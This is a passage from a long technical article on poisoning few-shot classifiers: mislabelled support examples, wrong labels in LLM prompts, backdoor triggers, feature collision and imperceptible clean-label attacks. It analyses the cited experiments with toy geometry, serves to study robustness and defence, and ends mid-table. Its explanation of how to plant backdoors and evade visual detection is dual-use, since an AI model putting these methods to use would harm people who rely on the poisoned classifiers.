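With 40% of images mislabelled, the gap between random and paired errors widened from 3.6 points in 5-shot tasks to 6.8 in 10-shot tasks. This makes sense because the two wrong images under each label in a 5-shot task come from the same class a quarter of the time when errors are random, so random errors often look like paired ones. In a 10-shot task, the four wrong images under each label are spread more evenly across the other classes.

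An encoder that scores higher on clean data is evidently not always more tolerant of poison, although better separation should bring more tolerance in the idealised case of round clouds of features. The same researchers tried features from another training method, negative margin. With clean labels these reached 69.7%, slightly better than ProtoNet's features, but with 20% of the labels wrong they fell to 59.9%, behind ProtoNet's 62.4%.

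### The same share in ordinary training

A similar share of wrong labels can cause losses this large even in a model trained on far more data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST), giving 5%, 10% or 20% of the images a random wrong label. With 20% of labels wrong, logistic regression lost 7.1 points on the digits and 5.0 on the clothing, and a linear support vector machine lost 5.0 and 6.0. ProtoNet's loss of 5.8 points is near the middle of this range.

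The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty. Logistic regression's error rate on the digits rose from 10% to 17%, a larger proportional increase than ProtoNet's rise from about 32% to 38%. Khan and Abusaqer also used a single random seed, and their support vector machine did slightly better on the clothing images with 20% of the labels wrong than with 10%, so differences of about a point mean little.

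The study's third classifier, a random forest, lost less than one point at every noise level. A random forest takes a vote among decision trees, here 100, each of which normally sees a different random sample of the data. Scattered wrong labels rarely change the result of the vote. By the algebra above, a classifier that averaged 800 images per digit should also lose very little accuracy, since the uneven pulls would nearly cancel and leave mostly the harmless shrinkage. A large dataset makes this protection possible, but logistic regression benefited much less from it. The study didn't test deep networks, so its results don't show which pattern they follow.

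At equal shares, then, few-shot classifiers are not unusually fragile. It just takes far fewer errors to reach a given share.

### When the model already recognises the classes

ProtoNet learns about a new class only from its support examples. CLIP can classify without any, which is called zero-shot classification, by comparing a photograph's features with the text vectors for "a photo of a kea", "a photo of a kaka" and so on. Prompt tuning improves on this by replacing the words "a photo of a" with a short series of vectors, often 16, which training adjusts to fit the support set. In the standard version, CoOp, all the classes share these vectors, and the class names and both encoders stay fixed.

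Prompt tuning withstands wrong labels better than a linear probe does. *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on the same image features, using 16 images per class. On OxfordPets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, mislabelling half the images cut the probe's accuracy from 74.8% to 36.6% and prompt tuning's from 87.9% to 73.1%.

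They then removed the constraints to find out which ones mattered. With half the labels wrong, accuracy dropped to 50.5% when training could also adjust the class names, and to 41.2% when it could adjust the whole text encoder. A linear classifier that started from CLIP's text vectors but could then move freely reached 44.2%. So the classifier needs a limit on how far it can move, as well as a good starting point. Because all the classes share the tuned vectors, a change that brings the name "kea" closer to a mislabelled kaka also moves every other name, which makes the correct labels fit worse.

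Bensaid and colleagues found that the class name improves accuracy about as much as four to eight correct examples. If it also carried that much weight in the kea prototype, one wrong photograph in five would make up only 8% to 11% of the average instead of 20%. The prototypes would then shrink by a factor of 0.86 to 0.90, instead of 0.75. This is only an illustration, since a name that improves accuracy as much as six images may not offset a wrong label as well as six images would.

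The protection is weaker when the wrong labels are plausible. Wu and colleagues also gave each mislabelled image the wrong label that CLIP ranked highest. With half the labels wrong, prompt tuning on OxfordPets scored 66.6% with these errors and 73.1% with random ones. The difference was under two points on the other three datasets they tried. If CLIP confuses keas with kakas, which a beginner is also likely to mix up, its knowledge of the names will help least with that mistake.

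A method that is robust to wrong labels can still do worse than using no labelled data, so how much mislabelling is tolerable depends partly on how accurate the model is without it. On OxfordPets, zero-shot CLIP scored 85.8% without any labelled images. Prompt tuning beat that with perfect labels but scored 84.6% with one label in eight wrong, so the user would have done better to ignore all 16 examples of each breed. On a dataset of textures, zero-shot CLIP scored only 42.3%, and prompt tuning scored 46.2% even with half the labels wrong.

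More recent results make plain prompt tuning look less robust. *TecoPrompt* (Shao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports the method's accuracy on OxfordPets, again with 16 images per class and the same type of image encoder. Accuracy was 76.5% with random errors in one label in eight and 47.0% with errors in half the labels, far below the 84.6% and 73.1% that Wu and colleagues reported. The most obvious difference is that training lasted 200 passes through the data instead of 50. Longer training gives the prompt more opportunity to fit the wrong labels, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of training length.

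When all of a breed's mislabelled images instead carried the label of the same other breed, accuracy with 50% of labels wrong was 38.7%. That is a little under half of prompt tuning's accuracy with clean labels, as one would expect if the classifier could narrow an image down to two breeds and then had to guess between them.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, explain how training can override what CLIP already gets right. Prompt tuning normally uses the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the image's label *y*. If $z_i$ is the model's score for class *i* before the conversion to probabilities, the slope of the loss is

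$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y]$$

The absolute values of these slopes add up to $2(1-p_y)$, so a label affects the scores more strongly when CLIP gives it a lower probability. If CLIP gives a correct label a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.2. If it gives a wrong label a probability near zero, the total is close to 2, ten times as much. In the first pass through a dataset with 60% wrong labels, Li and colleagues found values near the maximum of 2 for mislabelled images.

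Wu and colleagues found that wrong labels had less influence in prompt tuning than in a linear probe. This seems to conflict with the result from Li and colleagues, but Li's group measured how strongly wrong labels push on the class scores, while Wu's group measured how much of that push reached the tuned vectors. The shared prompt seems to absorb much of a strong push, but not all of it.

Results with a different loss support this diagnosis. In *NLPrompt*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of prompt with mean absolute error, whose gradient approaches zero when the model gives a label a very low probability. As the share of wrong labels rose, accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, barely changed with this loss but dropped significantly with cross-entropy.

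More data doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues used whole training sets instead of 16 images per class, and on photographs of cars zero-shot CLIP scored 65.3%. Plain prompt tuning beat that score with 40% random errors (71.6%) but not with 60% (61.8%). When each class's errors all went to one other class, it beat zero-shot CLIP with 20% errors (69.4%) but not with 30% (60.0%). These concentrated errors therefore did about as much damage as twice as many random ones. The algebra for prototypes gives the same two-to-one ratio when there are many classes, since concentrated errors multiply the separations by 1 − 2*a* and random errors multiply them by almost 1 − *a*. The ratio is only a rule of thumb, since on a flower dataset 30% concentrated errors did considerably more damage than 60% random ones.

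### Wrong labels in a prompt

A language model can also learn a classification task from a few labelled examples that the user writes in the prompt before the query. The model's parameters do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the examples act as the support set.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when all the labels in a prompt are systematically wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90.4% accuracy when it saw no examples. Eight correct examples raised this to 92.5%, while eight examples with the two labels swapped lowered it to 47.4%, close to chance. A single example with a swapped label lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on such tasks.

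In the paper's tests, 52.6% of the model's answers followed the inverted rule when the prompt contained inverted examples, compared with about 10% when it contained no examples. This suggests that the model partly learned the wrong rule and partly kept to what the words normally mean. The paper instead concludes that small language models cannot learn to invert their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But it defines this rate as the share of answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do, so the rate would be zero for any model.

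Other evidence also points to partial learning. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven models of roughly a billion parameters on tasks such as detecting sentiment and hate speech. They swapped the labels consistently and counted answers that followed the new rule as correct. All seven models did better with examples than without. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a language model adopted inverted labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than to adopt a persona.

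Adding more examples from the same unreliable source to a prompt can help or harm, depending on how many of the labels are wrong. In experiments by Wang, Tse and Zhu, five of the seven models improved with more examples when 75% of the labels were correct. When 25% or fewer were correct, more examples made the answers worse.

The pattern of the labels can matter more than their number. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six language models eight examples that all had the label "cat" and then asked about descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when both labels appeared equally often. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were. Measurements inside a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed that its middle layers encoded the right answer and later layers overrode it.

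The models were apparently treating the labels in the prompt as a complete list of the possible answers. Prior knowledge offers little protection against this error, because a model can recognise a dog and still answer "cat". A prototype classifier would fail in the same way, because without any examples labelled "dog" it has no dog prototype.

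## Backdoors planted with mislabelled examples

A dirty-label attacker who wants a classifier to mistake tagged kakapos for wekas adds the same small yellow tag to photographs of several species and labels them all "weka". These photographs have little in common except the tag, so a classifier that fits their labels is likely to learn that a tag means "weka". The untagged photographs don't correct this rule.

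Planting backdoors with mislabelled examples works very well in ordinary training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector that mistook stop signs with a sticker for speed limits, and it lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs. Their attacker does the training and can choose every setting. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know the model or its training data, can also succeed. They achieved over 90% success against face recognition by adding about 50 altered pictures to roughly 600,000.

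Simple classifiers learn backdoors too. Khan and Abusaqer put triggers on 5%, 10% or 20% of their training images of digits and clothing, and the attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time in every condition, even against linear classifiers. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.2 percentage points on the digits and 3.3 on the clothing. Random wrong labels on 20% of the same data had lowered the linear classifiers' accuracy by 5 to 7 points. But even the 5% condition used hundreds of altered images, while a few-shot attacker has only a handful.

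### Four attacks on 25 photographs

Liu and colleagues tried four established dirty-label attacks on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet. They averaged the results over 600 episodes and repeated the whole test five times.

The attacks differ mainly in their triggers. BadNet pastes a small patch onto the image. Blended, which comes from the face-recognition work, mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. Refool adds a reflection like those in photographs taken through a window. WaNet warps the image slightly, a change that networks detect very well but people tend to miss, according to *WaNet* (2021).

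The table gives attack success for the three classifiers, followed by their benign accuracy.

| Attack | Success, Baseline++ | Success, MAML | Success, ProtoNet | Accuracy, Baseline++ | Accuracy, MAML | Accuracy, ProtoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 18.1% | 17.3% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 69.9% |
| BadNet | 36.2% | 50.4% | 20.6% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| Blended | 52.3% | 65.6% | 21.1% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 50.5% |
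| Refool | 69.8% | 50.4% | 17.1% | 65.3% | 54.1% | 51.1% |
| WaNet | 59.7% | 44.0% | 20.7% | 46.2% | 54.0% | 26.3% |

Chance is 20% for both measures, so a success rate near 20% means that the trigger had no effect. The test seems to have included images of the target class, because the success rates in the first row are 17% to 19%, and a classifier with 70% accuracy would mistake only 7% or 8% of the other classes' images for the target. If so, images that belong to the target class account for part of each success rate. In that case, Refool's 69.8% on Baseline++ means that at least 62% of the triggered images from the other four classes received the attacker's label.

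The attacks did not implant a backdoor in ProtoNet. Their success rate stayed between 17% and 21%, but they lowered its benign accuracy by 19 to 44 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that ProtoNet resists backdoors because it does no training on the support set and only compares features.

The size of the damage is hard to explain, though. WaNet left ProtoNet with 26.3% accuracy, while even three wrong labels in five left it with 38.3% in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Putting other classes' images under the target label should also make the classifier give that label too often, which would raise the success rate above 20% even if the trigger had no effect. Liu and colleagues do not state the poisoned share behind their figures, so the cause is unclear.

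### Fitting the trigger or the classes

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the lack of data, which forces a trade-off between attack success and benign accuracy. The encoder gives a triggered image almost the same features as the clean original. If the attacker alters only a few images, the classifier fits the ordinary features of the classes and misses the trigger. If the attacker alters more, the classifier fits the trigger, but too few clean images remain for it to learn the classes.

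The evidence is a set of curves for Baseline++ at different shares of poisoned data and a t-SNE plot of the features, in which BadNet's images landed closest to the clean ones. The plot is only weak support for the explanation, because t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

A toy calculation makes the explanation more precise, using a prototype classifier and assuming no random variation between photographs. Let *D* be the distance between the kakapo and weka centres, and suppose that a tag shifts the features of any photograph by a distance *t*, at right angles to the line between the centres. Let *w* be the total weight of tagged kakapos labelled "weka" in the weka prototype. If one of the five photographs labelled "weka" is a tagged kakapo, *w* is 0.2.

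A new tagged kakapo lies at squared distance *t*² from the kakapo prototype, which has not moved. The weka prototype has moved a fraction *w* of the way from the weka centre towards the tagged kakapos, so its squared distance from the query is (1−*w*)²(*D*² + *t*²). The backdoor fires when the weka prototype is closer:

$$(1-w)^2(D^2+t^2) < t^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t > \frac{1-w}{\sqrt{w(2-w)}}\,D$$

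At *w* = 0.2, adding the tag must shift the features by more than 1.33*D*, which is more than replacing the kakapo with a weka would shift them.

The same geometry shows how much the backdoor harms the classification of ordinary photographs. Positions run from 0 at the kakapo centre to 1 at the weka centre, so the boundary between the two species starts at 0.5. The last column shows where the boundary ends up when the tag is only just strong enough to work.

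| Weight *w* of tagged kakapos | Shift needed | Boundary for untagged birds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.06*D* | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 1.33*D* | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.75*D* | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.58*D* | 0.33 |

An attacker with a weak trigger needs more weight in the prototype, and the extra weight pushes the boundary towards the kakapos, so the classifier mislabels more untagged kakapos as wekas. This is the trade-off that Liu and colleagues describe. A stronger trigger can avoid it. At *w* = 0.2 and a shift of 2*D*, the backdoor works and the boundary for untagged birds is back at exactly 0.5, because the tag has moved the weka prototype sideways as well as inwards. Beyond 2*D*, the boundary moves past the halfway point and the classifier starts to mislabel wekas instead. In this model, the trade-off therefore comes from weak triggers and isn't inevitable with a small support set.

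Using several species helps the attacker. With one tagged photograph of each bird under the label "weka", five of the nine photographs in that class carry a tag. If all the species centres are equally far apart, the necessary shift falls to 0.84*D*. That is still a large change for a small patch to cause, which fits ProtoNet's failure to learn any of the four backdoors.

Baseline++ and MAML can learn from smaller shifts than ProtoNet can because they fit parameters to the support set. With 25 examples and hundreds of feature dimensions, training can give a large weight to the direction in which the tag moves the features, amplifying a shift that would stay small in ProtoNet.

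### Whether the attacks failed

Liu and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are ineffective in few-shot learning because none combines high success with high benign accuracy. Refool's results on Baseline++ don't fit that conclusion very well. It reached 69.8% success with 65.3% benign accuracy, and an attacker would probably not consider that success rate a failure. The attack Liu and colleagues propose instead, which leaves every label correct, reached 89.1% success with 65.5% benign accuracy. Both attacks lowered benign accuracy by about six points.

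The trade-off between attack success and benign accuracy also looks less general when the triggers are compared. On Baseline++, Refool had a higher success rate than BadNet (69.8% versus 36.2%), with slightly higher benign accuracy. Only WaNet combined fairly high success with a collapse in benign accuracy.

The verdict is fairer for MAML. All four attacks cut its benign accuracy by about 11 points, with success rates of 44.0% to 65.6%. The proposed attack had a success rate of 81.2% and reduced benign accuracy by less than two points. Still, a backdoor that works half the time is well above chance. *Backdoor poisoning attacks against few-shot classifiers based on meta-learning* (Kato, Takahashi and Suzuki, 2023) also reports an effective backdoor against MAML, planted when the classifier adapts to its new task.

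On the larger TieredImageNet, Liu and colleagues measured higher success rates for all four attacks, from 55.9% for BadNet to 75.6% for Refool. Benign accuracy was 64.8% under Refool, 66.3% under the proposed attack and 75.1% with no attack. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced Refool in *Reflection Backdoor* and considered it successful in ordinary training because it achieved rates of at least 75.16% with reflections in less than 3.27% of the training data. By that standard, Refool's 75.6% in the few-shot setting would also count as a success.

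The original Refool was a clean-label attack, which added reflections only to images already in the target class, but it was classed as dirty-label in the few-shot test. Dirty-label attacks are easier because when a image is correctly labelled, the model can learn the genuine features of the class instead of the reflection.

A trigger's strength depends little on its size in the image. Liu and colleagues enlarged BadNet's patch from 6 to 26 pixels a side on images 84 pixels wide, increasing its coverage from 0.5% of the picture to nearly 10%. The attack's success rate rose only from 33.3% to 37.8%. In terms of the toy calculation, a patch that people can easily see may still give a small *t*, because the encoder determines how far the features move.

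An attacker who knows the encoder can search for a pattern that shifts image embeddings a long way. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, did this for prompt tuning with CLIP, in a system where each participant trains a prompt on its own images and a server averages the prompts. The malicious participants, a quarter of the total, added an optimised, nearly invisible noise pattern to some of their images and changed the labels to the target class. The attack succeeded 41.7% of the time on flowers, 34.8% on textures and 16.3% on pets, where guessing would score under 3%. Accuracy on clean images from these datasets fell by at most three points. The backdoor survived averaging with the honest majority, even though both of CLIP's encoders were frozen and only the prompt could change. Some of this success may not depend on the poisoning, because a pattern optimised against a frozen encoder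 could also fool a clean classifier.

The four older attacks are very hard to carry out when each class has only one example. An attacker who adds the trigger to the only kakapo photograph and labels it "weka" gives the classifier one example of the trigger but removes its only example of a kakapo. Liu and colleagues found that BadNet could not teach the classifier both the trigger and the original class in this setting.

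### Tables of labelled rows

A dirty-label backdoor can work almost perfectly with ten altered examples when the trigger is strong and clean data are plentiful. The evidence comes from tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled rows, called the context, as input and predict the labels of new rows. They don't train on the task, so the context serves as the support set, although it is usually much larger.

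Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL on recognising malicious network traffic. Each context held 2,000 rows, half benign and half malicious, and each result is an average of five trials. The attacker put a trigger on some of the rows, labelled them benign, and then tried to get the models to classify malicious traffic carrying the same trigger as benign.

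Altering ten rows, or 0.5% of the context, was enough to plant a backdoor. On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, attack success was 95.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% for TabICL. On N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from infected household devices, it was 100% and 99.7%, respectively. When the attacker altered 2% of the rows, success on CIC-IDS2017 rose to 100% for both models. Success stayed above 91% whichever columns held the trigger.

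Wrong labels without a trigger did much less harm. Nassiri and colleagues relabelled malicious rows as benign and measured ordinary accuracy, which started above 99%. With 20% of labels wrong, TabPFN-2.5 still scored 98.9% on CIC-IDS2017, while TabICL fell to 88.2%, though with a standard deviation of 7 points between trials. With 10% wrong, TabICL had scored 99.2%.

TabICL's accuracy on ordinary rows was 99.9% when the backdoor poisoned the same 20% of the context. The trigger apparently limits the damage to rows that contain it. A model can associate the wrong labels with the trigger and still classify other rows correctly, whereas wrong labels on ordinary-looking rows blur the distinction between the classes. In the toy calculation, too, a strong enough tag leaves the boundary for untagged birds unchanged.

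For comparison, the study trained XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, on a clean copy of the data. Attack success against XGBoost was zero throughout, which shows that the trigger alone does not make malicious traffic look benign to a clean XGBoost model. It doesn't show that conventional models resist the attack, and the results from Khan and Abusaqer suggest that they don't.

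The abundance of clean data explains part of the difference from few-shot image tasks. No matter how the attacker uses ten rows, nearly a thousand clean examples of each class remain, so the model can learn both the trigger and the classes. In a 5-way 5-shot task, each altered photograph removes a clean example from a class that has only five. The attacker also has ten poisoned examples, compared with five for a dirty-label attacker who alters one image per class in the few-shot task, and for backdoors the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data.

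The strength of the trigger probably matters more. Nassiri and colleagues standardised the chosen columns and then set them to 10, which is ten standard deviations above the average. They describe this as an intentionally strong marker, and ordinary rows hardly ever contain such values. In the toy calculation, ten triggered rows among about a thousand labelled benign give a *w* of 0.01, so the trigger would have to shift the features by seven times the distance between the classes. A photograph has no obvious equivalent, because pixel values have a fixed range and the encoder may largely ignore a patch. The study also lists weaker triggers, down to a quarter of a standard deviation, but reports no success rates for them, so it is unclear how much the near-perfect success depends on a strong trigger.

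### One mislabelled copy

An attacker who knows the exact query in advance doesn't need a trigger. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) chose a row that the model classified correctly and replaced a random row in the context with a mislabelled but otherwise exact copy of it. The experiment covered 30 datasets, each with up to 2,400 context rows.

One mislabelled copy of a row reversed 53% of TabICL's predictions and 65% of TabPFN's on average, and three copies reversed almost all of them. The models' performance on other rows hardly changed. Copies with the correct label reversed almost nothing, so the wrong label was responsible. A single mislabelled copy never reversed the prediction when the context already contained a duplicate of the row with the right label.

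The result depends heavily on how a classifier uses its examples. Alparslan also trained conventional models on the same poisoned data. One copy reversed 98.7% of a random forest's predictions but only 1.8% of a logistic regression's. A prototype classifier should behave more like the logistic regression. If one of five "weka" photographs is an exact copy of a typical kakapo query, the weka prototype is still 0.8*D* away from that query, while the kakapo prototype is very close to it.

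It is therefore surprising that TabICL is so easy to steer. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that a rule much like ProtoNet's, assigning each query to the nearest class average, reproduces nearly all of TabICL's accuracy. One row among hundreds can barely move such an average, and Alparslan confirmed that the averages hardly changed. Instead, the query's features moved towards the wrong class. TabICL computes these features after reading the labelled rows, so a bad label can change them. Averaging protects a classifier from a single bad example only if that example can't also influence the features, as in ProtoNet, whose encoder processes each photograph separately and never sees the labels in the support set.

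TabPFN works more like a vote in which each labelled row's weight depends on the query. In cases where one mislabelled copy reversed the prediction, Alparslan found that the copy received 31% of the weight on average, too little to win alone. The copy also raised the combined weight of the correctly labelled rows in the wrong class from 11% to 45%, and these rows supplied the rest of the weight needed to reverse the prediction.

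### Choosing rows without changing them

Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who can choose which genuine rows enter the context but cannot change their labels or features. This attacker filled up to 20% of the context with rows unusually close to the opposite class, to confuse the model about the boundary. The attack had no systematic effect. On CIC-IDS2017, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.6% for TabPFN-2.5 and from 99.8% to 99.7% for TabICL, and it did not decline steadily even on the tenth of test rows nearest to the opposite class.

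That is weak evidence about clean-label attacks in general. The attacker had little chance of doing damage, because at least 1,600 randomly chosen rows remained in the context and accuracy started above 99%. The attacker also ranked the rows by distance before standardising the columns, so columns with large values may have dominated the ranking, and the chosen rows may not have been close to the boundary in the data the models received.

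## Attacks that leave every label correct

A supplier who wants to poison the conservation group's 25 photographs does better to keep the labels correct, because anyone who knows the birds and looks through the set will notice a kakapo labelled "weka". A visible trigger can still expose the attack, though. Liu and colleagues point out that a victim who sees the same odd patch on several photographs may suspect poisoning and then watch for the patch in later queries.

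The attacker can avoid both problems by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Liu and colleagues change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, and describe the result as imperceptible. The photograph still shows a weka and has the label "weka", but the encoder gives it different features. Wang and colleagues found it very hard to tell by eye whether a correctly labelled image was poisoned.

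Faint changes also remove the need to keep the poisoned share low to avoid discovery. If nobody can see the changes, altering all 25 photographs is hardly riskier than altering one. A poisoned share of 100% then becomes practical for anyone who supplies the whole set. (An attacker who supplies only some of the photographs can still alter only those.)

### Colliding with a chosen query

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced feature collision, an attack that aims to get one known query misclassified. Suppose a smuggler wants the classifier to label one particular kakapo photograph "weka". The smuggler takes a genuine weka photograph and looks for a small change δ that gives it almost the same features as the kakapo photograph:

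$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert f(\mathbf{x}_{\text{weka}}+\delta)-f(\mathbf{x}_{\text{query}})\rVert + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The left term brings the features together, the right term keeps the change small, and λ sets the balance between them. A person sees a correctly labelled weka, but in feature space the photograph is a near copy of the query, with a label that is wrong for the query. It therefore acts much like the mislabelled rows that reversed the predictions of tabular models. When a linear classifier fits the label "weka" to this photograph, its boundary tends to move far enough that the query is classified as a weka too. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the attack as well suited to victims who freeze an encoder and train only a linear layer on top, as many few-shot users do.

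A prototype classifier has no boundary to fit, so the attacker has to drag a class average towards the query. By the earlier calculation, one copy of a typical query among five photographs is not enough, but that calculation ignored how much photographs of the same species differ. Let σ be the typical distance of a photograph's features from its species' centre and *D* the distance between the two centres. Suppose also that these individual differences point in unrelated directions, which is roughly true in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If *m* of the five weka photographs collide with the query, the weka prototype is closer to it than the kakapo prototype when

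$$\left(1-\tfrac{m}{5}\right)^2\left(D^2+\sigma^2+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{5-m}\right) < \tfrac{6}{5}\,\sigma^2$$

One collision is enough if *D* is below 0.79σ, two if it is below 1.41σ, and three if it is below 2.45σ. The attacker must therefore alter more photographs when the encoder separates the species widely relative to the variation within each.

Wang and colleagues ran feature collision against ProtoNet and linear probing on CLIP and DINOv2 features, and found that both classifiers tolerated only a small number of poisoned examples. To make the attack strong, they set λ to zero, which removes the penalty on large changes. In one version they also altered photographs in every class, and for linear probing they replaced some images of the query's true class with images of another class, which amounts to mislabelling. The experiment shows that these classifiers are fragile but leaves open whether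 invisible changes are enough to break them.

Some evidence suggests that attacks do much less damage when the poisoned images have to look normal. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) attacked a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, using the full CIFAR-10 dataset. The strongest version of one attack lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 59.6%. Without the poisoned images that looked abnormal, accuracy was 86.4%, so about four-fifths of the damage came from images that a careful check might catch.

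Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the exact query. According to *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), attacks designed around a single image are ineffective when the victim's photographs vary unpredictably. A photograph of the same kakapo from another angle has different features. The paper's attack therefore targets several images at once.

### Lowering accuracy on every query

An attacker who doesn't know the queries can try to make the classifier worse at all of them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, did this to MAML, which takes a few gradient steps on the support set. Their method calculates how changing each pixel would affect the adapted network, then changes the pixels to make the network worse. The attacker uses the clean support images as a substitute for the queries.

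The experiment used 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet with the same 3% limit on pixel changes. An algorithm chose which images to alter, adding the most damaging one at each step. The table gives accuracy for three different numbers of gradient steps, averaged over tasks in which the clean classifier scored above 55%.

| Images altered, of 25 | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
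| 1 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, one faintly altered image with the right label lowered accuracy by 9 to 15 points. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, five random wrong labels, one under each class, lowered MAML's accuracy by 10 points, or about two points each. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Xu's group chose the most harmful images and Liang's group chose at random. Still, it shows that a correctly labeled example can do harm. Random noise of the same strength lowered accuracy by only about one point, even when added to ten images, so the damage comes from the direction of the changes.

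With ten altered images, the attack cancelled out all the benefit of meta-training, leaving MAML less accurate (23.4%) than a network that started from random parameters and was trained on the clean support set (27.5%).

The attack was weaker on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters that MAML classifies almost perfectly. Altering one image lowered accuracy by less than three points and altering five lowered it by about 20, even though Xu and colleagues allowed much larger pixel changes on this dataset. This fits the earlier observation that tasks with well-separated classes withstand more poison.

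Xu and colleagues also tried to make the classifier fail on one class by altering only the images of another. This worked to some extent on MAML but hardly at all on ProtoNet, where altering weka photographs doesn't move the kakapo prototype. For ProtoNet to misclassify most kakapos as wekas, the weka prototype would have to be closer to them than their own average is. Causing it to misclassify one unusual kakapo, the aim of feature collision, is much easier.

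Oldewage and colleagues developed a similar attack, adversarial support poisoning, and tested it on larger tasks. It optimises all the altered images together so that their effects reinforce each other, backpropagating through the step in which the classifier adapts to the support set. The attacker computes the changes using one batch of labelled queries, and the researchers then measure accuracy on new queries.

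Oldewage and colleagues mainly attacked Simple CNAPs, a classifier that resembles ProtoNet except that the support set also adjusts the encoder. A poisoned image can therefore affect the features of every query as well as the average of its own class. The attack altered 20% of the images in every class, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range. Oldewage and colleagues report similar outcomes for MAML and ProtoNet.

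The swap attack, used for comparison, needs much less computation. It puts ordinary adversarial images in the support set with their correct labels. Each image is altered separately to fool a classifier that has already adapted.

| Dataset | No attack | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
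| ImageNet | 52.2% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| MNIST digits | 90.3% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

On the nine datasets that Oldewage and colleagues plotted, the joint attack removed between 24% and 91% of the original accuracy on new queries, and the swap attack between 5% and 53%. Randomly mislabelling 20% of each class removed less than a tenth of ProtoNet's accuracy. Victims would probably notice a large drop as soon as they used the classifier, even if they could find nothing wrong with the photographs. An earlier paper by Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, reports that a form of adversarial training made the classifiers significantly more robust.

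### A trigger hidden in all 25 photographs

A backdoor is harder to notice because ordinary queries still get the right answers. An attacker can plant one without wrong labels by making correctly labelled images collide with triggered images instead of with one query. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies the same idea to speech recordings, though with a large number of poisoned examples.

Liu and colleagues designed an attack of this kind for few-shot classifiers. They first compute a trigger, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels that shifts the features of any image as far as possible. They then make faint changes to all 25 support images, which keep their correct labels. These changes move the features of the target class towards those that the patch would produce, and the features of every other class away from them. The patch itself appears only on the queries that the attacker wants misclassified.

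The toy calculation for yellow tags suggests why this works so much better than wrong labels. Suppose again that the trigger shifts features by a distance *t*, at right angles to the line between the kakapo and weka centres. Let the faint changes move the weka photographs a distance *s* in the trigger's direction and the kakapo photographs the same distance in the opposite direction. A triggered kakapo is then closer to the weka prototype when

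$$D^2+(t-s)^2 < (t+s)^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad ts > \frac{D^2}{4}$$

If the trigger shifts features by 2*D*, the faint changes to the support set need to shift them by only *D*/8. A strong trigger can make up for very weak changes to the support set, and the attacker can make the trigger strong because the victim doesn't see it before the classifier is in use. For ordinary birds, the boundary stays exactly halfway between the species, because the two prototypes have moved equally far from the line.

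In 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, the attack had these results:

| Classifier | Attack success | Benign accuracy | Benign accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
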